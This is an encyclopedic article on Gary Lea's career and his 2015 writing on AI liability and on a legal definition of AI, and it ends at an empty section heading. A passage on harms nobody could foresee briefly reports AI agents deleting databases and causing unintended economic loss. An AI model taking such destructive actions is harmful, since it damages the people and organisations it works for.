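# Gary Lea: career and writing on artificial intelligence law

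## Intellectual property, software and technical standards, 1994–2014

Gary Lea is a legal scholar who has worked on intellectual property (legal rights over creations and signs, chiefly patents, copyright and trade marks), computer law and technical standards. Technical standards are published specifications that let products from different makers work together or meet a set level of safety. He later became "Visiting Researcher in Artificial Intelligence Regulation" at the Australian National University (ANU), according to the World Economic Forum's page *Gary Lea*. He wrote "AGI Safety Literature Review" (2018) with the computer scientists Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or outdo people at many different kinds of mental work.

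Lea, a trade mark lawyer, is an unexpected co-author for such a survey. The ANU post partly explains his involvement, and his earlier subject probably explains more of it. From the mid-1990s he wrote about how companies and committees set the rules for a new technology, often before any legislature considers the matter, and about what happens when private legal rights obstruct that process.

### Degrees and posts

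The legal publisher Family Law lists Lea's degrees as a bachelor's in law (LLB Hons), a master's in law (LLM) and a research master's (MPhil). It does not name the universities, and where Lea studied remains unclear.

*Telecommunications standardization and intellectual property rights* (Shurmer and Lea, 1995) lists Lea at the University of Reading, his earliest documented post. By 2002 he had moved to Queen Mary, University of London. The contributor notes in AbeBooks' listing for the essay collection *Global Intellectual Property Rights* place him at its Centre for Commercial Law Studies. SIIT2003 (2003), a conference on information technology standards, listed him at the Queen Mary Intellectual Property Research Institute, though both affiliations may well describe the same job.

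The catalogue entries for Lea's 2004 article and 2005 book list no affiliation, and his employer between 2004 and 2009 is uncertain.

Lea's next known roles were in Canberra. According to Family Law, he was a consultant to Aruna Trade Mark Attorneys and an adjunct associate professor at the University of Canberra between 2010 and 2014. The dates probably apply to both roles, but the publisher's wording could mean that they apply only to the consultancy. It is also unclear whether Lea taught at the university. Universities commonly give adjunct titles to practitioners and outside scholars who hold no salaried post, and none of these profiles mentions a course, in Canberra or in England.

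### Software: the appearance of a program, and who pays for it

The *Gary Lea* page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, begins in 1994 with two short pieces in *Computer Law & Security Review*, a journal for lawyers who deal with technology. One is titled simply "Intellectual property". The other, Lea's *Passing off and the protection of program look & feel* (1994), is a two-page piece on a problem that troubled software companies at the time.

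A program's "look and feel" is the part a user sees and handles, including the menu layout, the icons and the way the screen responds to commands. Copyright protects the code as a text. A rival who studies the screens and writes new code to reproduce them has not copied that text, and there was heavy litigation over whether copyright extends beyond the code. Apple sued Microsoft in 1988 over the resemblance between Windows and the Macintosh interface, and by 1994 it was losing.

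Another route is passing off, the tort in English law of presenting one's goods as another's. The House of Lords restated its elements in 1990, in a dispute over lemon juice sold in plastic lemons. The claimant must show that buyers associate the product's appearance with one source, that the defendant's version leads them to think it comes from that source, and that the claimant suffers damage as a result. The maker of the original plastic lemon won, although anyone may sell lemon juice. Passing off is attractive to a software company because it needs no registration, has no fixed expiry date, and does not require proof that anyone copied code.

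The elements of passing off are hard to apply to a program. If users know a program by its name and not by its menus, the menus have no reputation to protect. A competitor who puts its own name on the box and the opening screen removes much of the risk of confusion. In 1994 people generally bought software in a sealed box, so they saw the look and feel only after paying, too late for it to mislead them into buying. A good menu layout is also part of what the buyer is paying for, unlike a plastic lemon that shows whose juice is inside, and judges are reluctant to let one trader own a useful feature for ever. On these principles passing off would prevent deceptive clones but not honestly labelled ones. The software companies wanted much more protection than that, though preventing deception is arguably the purpose of the tort.

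Lea (2002) returned to software in *Digital Millennium or Digital Dominion*, writing from the perspective of the countries that import it. The paper begins with the Bangalore Declaration, which delegates endorsed in November 1998 at a meeting under the auspices of the United Nations Industrial Development Organisation. The delegates held that information technology gave developing nations a historic chance to create wealth and escape poverty. Lea called them "cautious optimists" because they also recognised dangers: rising debt, social and technical dislocation, loss of cultural diversity, loss of privacy and greater risks to national security.

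Lea's subtitle also refers to the effect of intellectual property rights in software on those countries. A World Trade Organization agreement of 1994 requires member states to protect programs by copyright, which raises the price of software where people had been copying it freely. Local programmers gain rights in their own work in return, but this benefit grows only as a country develops a software industry. The chapter appeared in a collection critical of such rules, which the publisher's synopsis describes as the product of strategic behaviour by multinationals "rather than democratic dialogue". The synopsis can't be taken as Lea's own view, because the collection had a dozen other contributors, including campaigners, a barrister and the geneticist John Sulston.

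### Patents inside standards

Most of Lea's early research concerned the conflict between patents and technical standards. A standard is worth having only if everyone uses the technology it describes. If that technology is patented, every company that follows the standard needs permission from the patent owner, who is entitled to refuse.

In *Intellectual property rights and standardization*, Bekkers, Verspagen and Smits studied GSM, the digital mobile telephone system that began in Europe and spread worldwide. They found that its designers paid a great deal of attention to intellectual property, mainly so that no single owner could hamper or block the standard. A public controversy over patents still arose while the standard was being developed.

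Suppose, using invented figures, that a committee must choose between two designs for a part that goes into every telephone. The patented design saves makers $1 per device compared with the other, which is free to use. Before the committee decides, the patent owner can charge at most $1 per device, because above that price the makers would do better with the free design. The committee chooses the patented design, factories buy tools for it, and other companies build equipment that depends on it. Switching now costs $10 per device. A maker that switched would also lose the $1 saving, so the owner can demand up to about $11. Over 100 million devices, the maximum charge rises from $100 million to $1.1 billion. The invention is no better than before, and the owner can demand the extra $1 billion only because other companies have spent money on adopting it.

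Economists call this hold-up. Eleven dollars is the most the owner could charge, and the actual fee may be lower because an owner who asks too much may end up with no licence fees at all. If the two sides split the gain from a deal evenly, the fee rises from 50 cents before the decision to $5.50 after it, which is still an elevenfold increase. The problem is worse when several owners hold patents on different parts of the same standard. If four of them each asked for the full $11, the fees would total $44, and a device with a margin of $30 would never reach the shops, even though every owner would have gained from its sale.

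Standards bodies have several defences, and each has a weakness:

- They can require members to disclose relevant patents before the vote. In the illustration this lets the committee bargain while the free design is still available. It fails if a member keeps quiet, or if the owner never joined the body.
- They can ask owners to promise licences on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. The promise rules out an outright refusal, but it leaves the price open, and $1 and $11 can each find a defender.
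- They can decline to adopt patented technology at all. Lemley (2000), a law professor then at Berkeley, pointed to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which controls the basic protocols of the internet and long refused to adopt proprietary standards. By 2000 it had changed that policy. The cost of a flat refusal is that the committee may have to pass over the better design.

The right amount of protection depends on how often hold-up happens, which researchers have not settled. Sceptics reply that systematic evidence of it is scarce, and they point to the opposite abuse, in which manufacturers use the patented technology, call every proposed fee unreasonable and put off paying for years. A rule that drives the fee towards zero also gives inventors a reason to keep their best work away from the committee. The illustration supports setting a price that reflects what the invention was worth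 before everyone was committed to it, but not the broader claim that patents are bad for standards. That price is hard to work out years later, when nobody can say for certain what the next best design would have saved.

Shurmer and Lea asked early on whether the conflict was "a fundamental dilemma". Five years later, Lemley still found that the legal literature had given the patent rules of standards bodies "surprisingly little treatment". Their paper appeared in a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery and as a chapter in *Standards Policy for Information Infrastructure*, a book on American policy for a national data network. According to the Belfer Center, the book has thirty-three contributions, some by independent analysts and some by interested parties such as AT&T and the American National Standards Institute. In the contents list reproduced by the bookseller Lehmanns,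 the chapter directly follows one by the economist Joseph Farrell, who argued for weaker intellectual property protection in network industries. The same part of the book opens with an essay by Jonathan Band on competing definitions of "openness". The definition mattered because almost everyone in the debate favoured open standards but disagreed over whether a standard that required a licence fee could count as open.

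Lea returned to the subject twice. CORDIS's *IEEE conference on standardisation and innovation in information technology* described SIIT2003, held in Delft, in the Netherlands, in October 2003, as a meeting of researchers, practitioners and policy makers. Lea sat on the programme committee with engineers, economists and sociologists, and contributed an eleven-page paper reviewing legal developments that affected technical standards in the United States and the European Union from 2001 to 2003. During that period, in 2002, the US Federal Trade Commission charged Rambus, a designer of memory chips, with concealing its patents from a standards committee on which it sat, which disclosure rules exist to prevent. The commission ruled against Rambus in its own proceedings but lost in 2008, when an appeal court held that using deception to charge higher fees did not by itself break competition law.

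*Standards and intellectual property rights* (Lea and Hall, 2004), a 23-page article in *Information Economics and Policy*, is the longer treatment and adds economics to the law. Its bibliography suggests which economic ideas it draws on. Jeffrey Rohlfs's 1974 theory of demand for communications services starts from the fact that a telephone is worth more to each subscriber when more people have one. A service can therefore fail for lack of early users even if everybody would like it once it was large. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1988) compared two ways to agree on a standard, negotiation in a committee and competition in the market. In their model the committee is slower but more likely to bring everyone to the same choice, and a mixture of the two does better than either. Steven Postrel's 1990 study of quadraphonic sound examines a case in which market competition went badly. Record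 companies backed incompatible four-channel systems in the 1970s, and buyers took up none of them in large numbers.

Lea and Hall also cite a survey of American research managers by Richard Levin and colleagues (1987). Outside a few industries such as drugs, the managers rated patents below other ways of profiting from an invention, such as getting to market first. If the same holds in telecommunications, a standards body that limits patent fees reduces the reward for invention less than patent owners fear. This argument does not extend to specialist firms that design technology but make no products, because they depend on licence fees and cannot profit from getting to market first.

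The economics index IDEAS records only four citations of the article, though the index leaves out most legal writing. One is in a 2006 report on standard setting and laboratory accreditation by the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's advisory body on economic policy. The article therefore reached people who advise on how a state should deal with private rule-makers.

### "Trade Marks: Law and Practice"

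Alongside his research, Lea worked on a textbook for practitioners, Alison Firth's "Trade Marks: Law and Practice". The first edition came out in 1995, after the Trade Marks Act 1994 overhauled British trade mark law. Among other changes, the Act let traders register the shape of goods and packaging, which they previously had to protect through passing off. Lea co-wrote the second edition with Firth and Peter Cornford (Firth, Lea and Cornford, 2005, *Trade marks*). The University of Hertfordshire's library catalogue credits all three and gives Lea's full name as Gary Richard Lea.

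Firth, Lea and Cornford also wrote the third edition of *Trade marks* (2012). Its sixteen chapters and 490 pages cover topics from the commercial functions of a mark through registration, infringement and licensing to European Union law and the Madrid system. Under that system, a trader can seek protection in many countries through one application. By then Lea was advising a firm in Canberra while co-writing a book on British law. British and Australian law overlap in this area, since both countries belong to the Madrid system and Australian courts also recognise passing off.

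His part in the fourth edition is less certain. A bookseller's description of *Trade Marks* (Firth, 2016) credits "Alison Firth and expert co-authors" without naming the others. Lea may have been one of them, or the edition may have reused his text from earlier editions. The publisher's page for the fifth edition, *Trade Marks* (LexisNexis, 2020), lists Cornford, Firth and Andrew Griffiths as contributors, but not Lea.

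## The ANU post and the 2015 article on liability for AI

Dated evidence of Lea's connection with ANU runs from August 2015 to July 2018. The World Economic Forum's *Who should we blame when artificial intelligence systems go wrong?* (2015), a reprint of an article Lea wrote that August, gives Lea's visiting title, as does Lea's *Why we need a legal definition of artificial intelligence* (2015), which followed in September. In May 2018, Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gave an ANU email address for each author, and the Stockholm conference that published it met in July. It is unclear whether Lea held one post throughout or two short ones.

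Two undated profiles omit the word "visiting". The Conversation, the website that first published both 2015 articles, lists Lea as a researcher in AI regulation, and Family Law describes Lea as "a researcher" at ANU and an independent trade mark consultant. Lea's post may have changed, but such profiles often shorten titles. A visiting researcher is a guest of the university, not a professor or lecturer there, and is usually appointed for a fixed term and often unpaid. The consultancy suggests that at least part of Lea's income still came from trade mark work.

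ANU's catalogue entry for the review by Everitt and colleagues lists Lea, with the first name misspelt "Garry", in the College of Engineering and Computer Science alongside both co-authors. Hutter worked there, and *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* records a later move to DeepMind in 2019. Lea's post was therefore most likely in computer science rather than law, although whoever compiled the entry may have given all three authors the same affiliation. No known staff page confirms this or gives the dates of the post, and no known public statement by Lea explains the move from trade marks to AI.

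### The tractor in the wrong field

*Who's to blame when artificial intelligence systems go wrong?* (Lea, 17 August 2015) treated regulation and liability as "two sides of the same safety/public welfare coin". Regulation aims to make AI systems as safe as possible before anything happens, and liability determines who must compensate the victim afterwards. Lea conceded that both seem less dramatic than the fear that AI will exterminate humanity, but cited the legal philosopher John Danaher for the view that prompt, thoughtful work on them could also help reduce that risk.

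Lea did not explain how. Possibly, a company that has to pay for small accidents will invest in testing and shut-off controls that also help to prevent large ones. Liability has limits, though, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody could collect damages after human extinction. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the most severe harms, and preventing those has to depend mainly on regulation.

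In Lea's first case, Farmer A tells a driverless tractor to drill seed in A's field, but it drills Farmer B's field instead. B sues in negligence, the part of civil law that compensates people for harm done by carelessness. B must show that the defendant owed B a duty to take care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused damage of a kind the law compensates.

Lea thought Farmer A was probably not liable. This conclusion follows almost entirely from his assumptions that A gave proper instructions and had no reason to do anything more, such as placing radio beacons at the field boundaries. A real Farmer A might have skipped an update or watched the tractor drift off course. But A could also be blamed too readily. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the wider problem of identifying who is responsible for what AI systems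 do. In an earlier draft, Porter and colleagues warned that keeping a human "in the loop" can leave the nearest operator with blame for malfunctions they could barely control.

The manufacturer may be liable, but Lea expected complex arguments about the standard of care. A court would ask what the industry's standards were and whether the tractor's specifications were appropriate in light of them. Lea's earlier subject is relevant here because, if a committee of tractor makers writes the standard, it also supplies much of the evidence about what a careful tractor maker does. Judges do not have to accept that evidence. In 1932 an American appeal court held tug owners responsible for lost barges because the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tugs carried them.

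Lea then asked what would happen if a third party had developed the AI system, or if it contained code from several developers. A negligence claim depends on showing that a particular person was careless, so B would have to find out whether the mistake was in the map, the positioning software or the steering program. The companies B might sue would hold the logs and code needed to find this out. A farmer with one spoilt crop could easily spend more on expert witnesses than the crop was worth.

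B's last difficulty is the nature of the loss. Courts readily compensate physical damage and the losses that flow from it, but they are wary of pure economic loss, meaning money lost without damage to the claimant's person or property. In a 1972 English case, for example, contractors cut the power cable to a steelworks. The court awarded £368 for metal spoilt in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it, but refused £1,767 for further batches that the works could not melt while the power was off.

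If the tractor tore up a growing crop, B has suffered property damage. If the field was bare, B has some unwanted seedlings and a lost season, which is harder to classify. An Australian dispute resembled Lea's example. In 2010 genetically modified canola blew from a Western Australian farm onto the organic farm next door, and the organic farmer lost certification for about 70% of the land. The farmer sued for roughly A$85,000. The canola had done no physical harm, so this was pure economic loss, and the claim failed in 2014 and again on appeal in September 2015, a few weeks after Lea's article appeared. The farmer had also sued in nuisance, one of two other torts that Lea set aside "for ease and speed", and that claim failed too.

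### Harm that nobody could foresee

In Lea's second case, set perhaps ten or twenty years after the first, an advanced, fully autonomous robot accidentally injures or kills someone, and the law has not substantially changed. Lea argued that as AI systems move away from classical algorithms, their behaviour will be unforeseeable, not just unforeseen by their makers. Negligence depends on the harm being foreseeable, which means that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised a real risk of it, even a fairly small one. Lea therefore concluded that possibly nobody would be liable.

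The argument is too quick to infer unforeseeable harm from unforeseeable behaviour. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp inside and it fell down the hole. The vapour exploded and the boy was badly burned. The House of Lords held that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not the precise way it comes about. The explosion was unforeseeable, but it was foreseeable that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned. Australia's High Court had taken a similar line two years earlier.

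On that approach, the maker of a strong, mobile robot can't escape liability by showing that the robot's decision to swing an arm was a complete surprise, because everyone knows that a heavy machine moving among people may hit one of them. For ordinary physical injury, then, the gap is much narrower than Lea suggested.

It doesn't close, for two reasons. First, much depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Shortly after *Hughes*, the English Court of Appeal considered a factory accident in which a cover slipped into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted a minute or two later because of a chemical reaction nobody knew about. Burns from a splash were foreseeable, but the injured worker lost because the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. A robot maker's lawyers would argue for a similarly narrow description of the harm.

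The second, more serious reason is that foreseeable harm does not create liability without carelessness. The victim must usually identify something a reasonable developer would have done differently. If the developer tested the robot as thoroughly as anyone knew how, and selling it at all was reasonable, there is no breach, however foreseeable the injury. Lea's conclusion that nobody may be liable can therefore still hold, but it depends more on the standard of care than on foreseeability.

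Lea's own argument works better for harms other than bodily injury. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe AI agents that delete databases, advise patients and generate legal documents. A general-purpose agent can cause kinds of loss that its developer never had in mind. Many of these losses are purely economic, which raises Farmer B's problem again. Porter and colleagues say only in their draft that liability gaps "arguably arise" with increasingly autonomous systems, which seems about right.

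### Who should pay

Lea considered making the robot itself liable but doubted that this would change much. An old friend had jokingly asked whether AI systems would really resemble the robot in Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", which obeys the law, has a conscience and owns "a hefty bank balance". A victim who won a judgment against a robot with no assets would collect nothing. If the law made the owner or maker fund the robot's account, the arrangement would in effect be insurance. Otherwise, a company could escape its debts by assigning them to a machine. In *A 'Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach' to Legal Responsibility for AI*, Ulgen starts from the same problem, that AI can cause harm but has no legal agency, and wants a human to be responsible at every stage from design to deployment.

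Lea therefore expected the law to turn back to manufacturers and developers, and suggested two ways of doing it. One was strict liability, under which the victim does not have to prove fault. Many countries already applied it to defective products. For example, a company might sell 10,000 robots. Testing that costs $2 million would prevent $3 million of injuries, and another $5 million of injuries would happen regardless. Under negligence, the company pays for the testing, because skipping it would be careless and would cost more, and the victims bear the remaining $5 million. Under strict liability, the company does the same testing and also pays the $5 million, which adds $500 to the cost of each robot. The robots are no safer in this example, but the victims receive compensation and the price reflects the danger. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to look for precautions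 that no court would have known to require.

The article does not mention some limits on strict product liability that matter for Lea's robot. The victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In Europe and Australia, a manufacturer also generally has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence seems to cover a wholly unforeseeable failure. The victim's best reply, which resembles the reasoning in *Hughes*, is that the defect is the robot's tendency to behave unpredictably around people, and that the maker knew about this tendency.

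Lea's other suggestion, a no-fault scheme that pays claims from a pool funded by the AI industry, avoids this problem because it does not require a defect. The United States has compensated people injured by certain vaccines in a similar way since 1988, using a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A flat levy charges careful and careless companies alike, so the scheme would lose the deterrent effect of liability unless contributions varied with each company's accident record. It would also need a rule for deciding which companies belong to the AI industry. Britain chose something in between for driverless cars. Under a 2018 Act, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

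### Standards, certification and expert advice

Lea called rigorous safety standards and safety certification "absolutely essential", and thought the institutions to run them would be tricky to design. Few people outside AI research understood the field, so Lea wanted expert committees to advise legislatures and governments as soon as possible. The article does not say who should sit on them. In 2015, as now, many of the best-informed people worked for companies that the rules would bind. Telecommunications committees had already faced the same problem with patents, a history Lea knew well. Requiring members to disclose their interests would be an obvious safeguard, but as in telecommunications, it would depend on their honesty.

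Lea also wanted the framework to take account of how much AI each country produces and imports, a concern that goes back to the 2002 paper on software and developing countries. An importing country has little influence over how foreign companies design their systems. Under mutual recognition, it would accept another country's safety certificates, so it would not have to repeat every test and makers would not need separate approval in each market. But an Australian buyer would then depend on the least careful certifier in the arrangement. Lea raised mutual recognition only as a possibility, along with future treaties, and left open how countries would check one another's work.

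The article treats certification and liability separately, though each could support the other. Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer writing at about the same time, proposed that companies with certified AI systems should be liable only for negligence, while those selling uncertified systems should face strict liability. This would give companies a financial reason to seek certification even if it was voluntary. ANU RegNet's *Governance of AI Through Enterprise-Wide Private Standards* later made a related case for private standards such as ISO 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage AI risks. It starts from a more pessimistic view than Lea's, that regulation and liability alone will be largely ineffective because technology outpaces the rules and responsibility for computer-based decisions is hard to assign. But ISO 42001 is a standard for management systems, so a company can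 meet it and still sell a dangerous robot.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union has gone furthest towards the strict liability that Lea proposed. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and the developer as a manufacturer, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely.

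The directive keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects, and member states may restrict it. According to its preamble, however, a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This comes close to answering Lea's robot case directly, though a preamble guides judges without binding them as an article would.

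Farmer B gains almost nothing from the directive, which covers death, injury and property damage but excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, as most farmland is. B would still have to sue under national law and usually prove fault. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made such claims easier by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to what the AI system did. The European Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement.

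The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Australia has no dedicated AI law. The country relies on existing statutes, voluntary standards and a new AI Safety Institute. ANU Law School's *Should Australia's approach to governing AI be implemented globally?* describes a shift from a single AI statute to amended legislation and guidance from regulators. The Productivity Commission's *Making the most of the AI opportunity* likewise advises governments to check first whether existing rules cover a risk, and to try technology-neutral rules before AI-specific ones. Ian Gribble, a Canberra consultant who writes for the Lowy Institute, objects that other countries are moving ahead quickly with purpose-built rules.

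More than a decade after the article, Australia has no AI statute, but its consumer law makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by goods with safety defects, and it counts computer software as goods. Someone hurt by Lea's robot could therefore sue without proving negligence, though the manufacturer would have a defence if the defect was undiscoverable. Farmer B, in the wayward tractor example, could not do the same, because the provisions on damage to land protect only land in private use.

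## The 2015 argument for a legal definition of AI

In September 2015, a month after the article on liability, Lea argued that regulators needed a usable definition of AI soon because laws and policies "simply will not operate without one". The Conversation published the article, the World Economic Forum reprinted it, and Popular Science republished it as *The Struggle To Define What Artificial Intelligence Actually Means*.

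### What a regulator needs to define

Lea gave two examples. A rule against false advertising must establish which products can be advertised as AI, and the laws of war must establish how to treat the next generation of automated weapons.

Lea stated the premise too strongly. In the tractor case, a court could decide Farmer B's claim without asking whether the tractor was intelligent. Even false advertising doesn't strictly require a definition. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI, under ordinary rules against misleading clients. A definition becomes necessary when a law singles AI out. The safety certification that Lea had called for in August would do this, and manufacturers would have to know before selling a product whether it needed a certificate.

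Lea accepted that a single definition might not be enough in the long run. He pointed to "goodwill", whose meaning also depends on where it is used, a natural comparison for a trade mark lawyer. In the law of passing off, goodwill is the attraction that brings customers to a business, while in accounting it is the amount by which the purchase price of a business exceeds the value of its identifiable net assets.

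For "artificial", Lea suggested "not occurring in nature or not occurring in the same form in nature". The second half covers devices built from modified biological material, but it may be too broad. People bred Labradors into a form that does not occur in nature, and a Labrador guide dog pursues goals in streets, shops and railway stations. Lea's wording doesn't exclude the dog, though a judge would surely find a way to. The European Union instead requires an AI system to be "machine-based", a term that the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) extend to biological systems if they provide computing capacity.

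Lea found "intelligence" harder to define and thought it a minefield, especially if it includes consciousness, thought, free will or mind. In 2014 the Russian businessman Dmitry Volkov had brought leading philosophers together on a yacht to discuss such questions. They reached no consensus, and David Chalmers, who was among them, doubted that philosophers would reach one within the next century. Lea proposed setting the dispute aside for a while and focusing on a regulator's immediate interest, which is the products of AI scientists and engineers and any risks those products pose to the public. Lea concluded that the meaning of "intelligence" that matters most for now is the one most of those scientists and engineers use.

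The first part of this argument is sound, since an inspector can test a robot's brakes without deciding whether the robot has a mind. The conclusion is weaker. If the regulator is concerned about risk, the obvious thing to define is whatever creates it, which may have little to do with the makers' idea of intelligence.

### Why Lea chose the Legg–Hutter definition

According to Lea, researchers until the mid-2000s tended to explain artificial intelligence by contrasting it with human intelligence, which left psychologists with the problem of defining intelligence. In November 2007 John McCarthy, an AI pioneer, wrote that there was not yet a solid definition that avoided this comparison. A month later, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Hutter, who later co-wrote with Lea, listed an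 ANU address in that paper.

Lea saw two advantages in the definition. It was based on abilities and environments, which a regulator could specify and measure, and its emphasis on goals also covered learning, planning and problem solving. It also suited the decision to set philosophy aside, because Legg and Hutter treated consciousness and free will as relevant only so far as they measurably affect performance.

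Lea cited no evidence that most AI researchers accepted the definition. The paper offers some, because its survey includes several definitions by other AI researchers that also centre on achieving goals in varied conditions. One was McCarthy's, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The idea was therefore less novel but more representative than Lea's account suggests.

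Lea quoted only the verbal definition. Legg and Hutter also expressed it as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from the history of actions, observations and rewards so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one example the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and the reward is the coins.
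- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect in a given environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the sum over all the environments, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

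The factor 2 to the power −K(μ) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits less than a millionth. An agent therefore gains about a hundred times as much from earning a tenth of the possible reward in the simpler environment as from a perfect score in the more complex one.

Legg and Hutter justified this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more elaborate formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer counts as wrong on intelligence tests.

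The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had devised some years earlier. At each step AIXI estimates how likely each environment in E is, based on the environment's simplicity and what has happened so far, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run it, because no program can compute K for every environment.

### The obstacles Lea admitted

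Lea's first concern was that a computer can only approximate AIXI, because its time and space are limited. This matters less to a regulator, who wants to measure products rather than build AIXI. But nobody can calculate a product's exact score either, because K is incomputable. Legg and Hutter proposed estimating the score by testing the agent in a large sample of simulated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the idea in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test was "not straightforward".

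Another difficulty, which Lea did not mention, is that complexity depends on the language the programs are written in. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple languages to make little difference to highly intelligent machines. In July 2015, however, Hutter and Jan Leike, a doctoral student at ANU, published a proof that, depending on the language chosen, any computable agent can score close to the maximum and AIXI itself can score close to the minimum. The languages in the proof are contrived, but a company whose product fell just on the wrong side of a legal threshold would have strong reason to dispute the choice of language. The dispute would probably end up before a standards committee.

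The second obstacle was that AIXI has no model of itself. It considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and AIXI is not computable, so none of those environments can contain it. It could not recognize that a particular machine in the room was doing its thinking. Lea noted that a recent variant, "reflective AIXI", might change this. This limitation is serious for anyone who designs agents, but it hardly affects a legal definition, because the formula can score any agent, whether or not the agent can model itself.

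The last obstacle Lea identified is the most serious. To test and certify products, regulators have to divide intelligence into abilities such as movement and communication, and Lea saw that this might conflict with a definition based on general intelligence. Suppose a care robot talks well and moves badly, while a warehouse robot does the reverse. The two could have the same overall score, so an inspector could not use it to determine which one moves badly.

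The weighting makes this worse. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Regulators have a practical reason to reject it too. A busy road or a hospital ward takes many bits to describe, so it counts for almost nothing in the total, even though a failure there would hurt someone.

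### A thermostat, a chess program and an AI agent

Lea thought that, for consumers, the question was essentially how to distinguish actual AI from "just another programmable box". The formula scores agents on a scale but sets no threshold for what counts as AI. Even an agent that acts at random scores above zero, because some environments reward whatever it does.

An ordinary thermostat is artificial and has a goal, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees, but it plainly fails the "wide range" test because it does only one simple thing. A thermostat that learns a household's routine is harder to classify because it can adapt to thousands of different homes but only heats them. Whether those homes count as a wide range of environments depends on how finely one divides environments, which the definition doesn't specify.

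Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, raises the opposite problem. It scores very well at chess and close to zero on everything else, and Legg and Hutter point out that it would have been useless if the rules had changed. They rank it below a crude learning program that only keeps a table of its observations, actions and the rewards that followed. Any threshold that excluded the crude program would therefore also exclude Deep Blue, one of the most famous AI systems.

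A present-day AI agent passes the test easily, since one built on a large language model may write software, search the web and answer a company's customers in a single afternoon. But the agent's boundaries are unclear. The same model can chat harmlessly in one product and move money in another that connects it to a bank account. A regulator would have to decide whether to score the model alone, the model with its tools, or each customer's set-up, and the result could change whenever someone added a tool.

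### Should the law define AI at all?

A definition based on ability can also miss systems that are dangerous because they work badly. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, gives the example of a driverless car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians. The car might not count as intelligent because it fails to achieve its goals, but it obviously needs regulating.

Schuett, a legal scholar, set six requirements for a legal definition. It should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. In Schuett's assessment, existing definitions of AI clearly met only the flexibility requirement. Schuett therefore advised lawmakers to drop the term and define whatever causes a particular risk, whether that is how developers make a system, what people use it for, or what it can do. For example,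 a law might cover facial recognition systems that use supervised learning, which means they learn from labelled examples, and that are used for law enforcement.

This is more precise but narrower. Schuett conceded that definitions based on design, use or capability each leave out some systems that need regulation. Combining these criteria as conditions leaves out more, since the example rule would not cover a police system trained by another method.

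In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) doubted that a right definition existed. They advised lawmakers to regulate "verbs, not nouns", meaning behaviour instead of things. They preferred courts to decide case by case where the law has to tell robots from other entities. If a written definition was unavoidable, they wanted regulators to write it and keep it short-term. Their examples of careless drafting include American vehicle standards that assume a human driver, and so might exclude self-driving cars even if they drive better than people.

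Lea's position offers a good answer to one objection to defining AI in law. Stanford Law School's *Mark Lemley Proposes We Embrace The Ineffable Nature of AI* quotes the argument that a law defining AI as it stood a decade earlier would probably have missed today's neural networks. That risk applies to definitions that list techniques. The Legg–Hutter definition is based on performance, regardless of how the machine works, so a version from 2007 still fits the agents of 2026.

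Lea could also reply that rules about behaviour come too late for certification, because a manufacturer needs to know what to test before an accident, and a court rules only afterwards. A general-purpose agent also has no fixed use that a law could specify. Schuett recognised this problem for AGI and proposed defining capabilities that might lead to it, such as a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly.

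None of this shows that the category has to be "AI", since a certification law could cover driverless vehicles or surgical robots without using the term. Schuett counts Lea among those who want a single legal definition, but Lea's remark about goodwill allows for several. On that reading, their views are fairly similar, and they disagree about where to start.

### The definitions now in use

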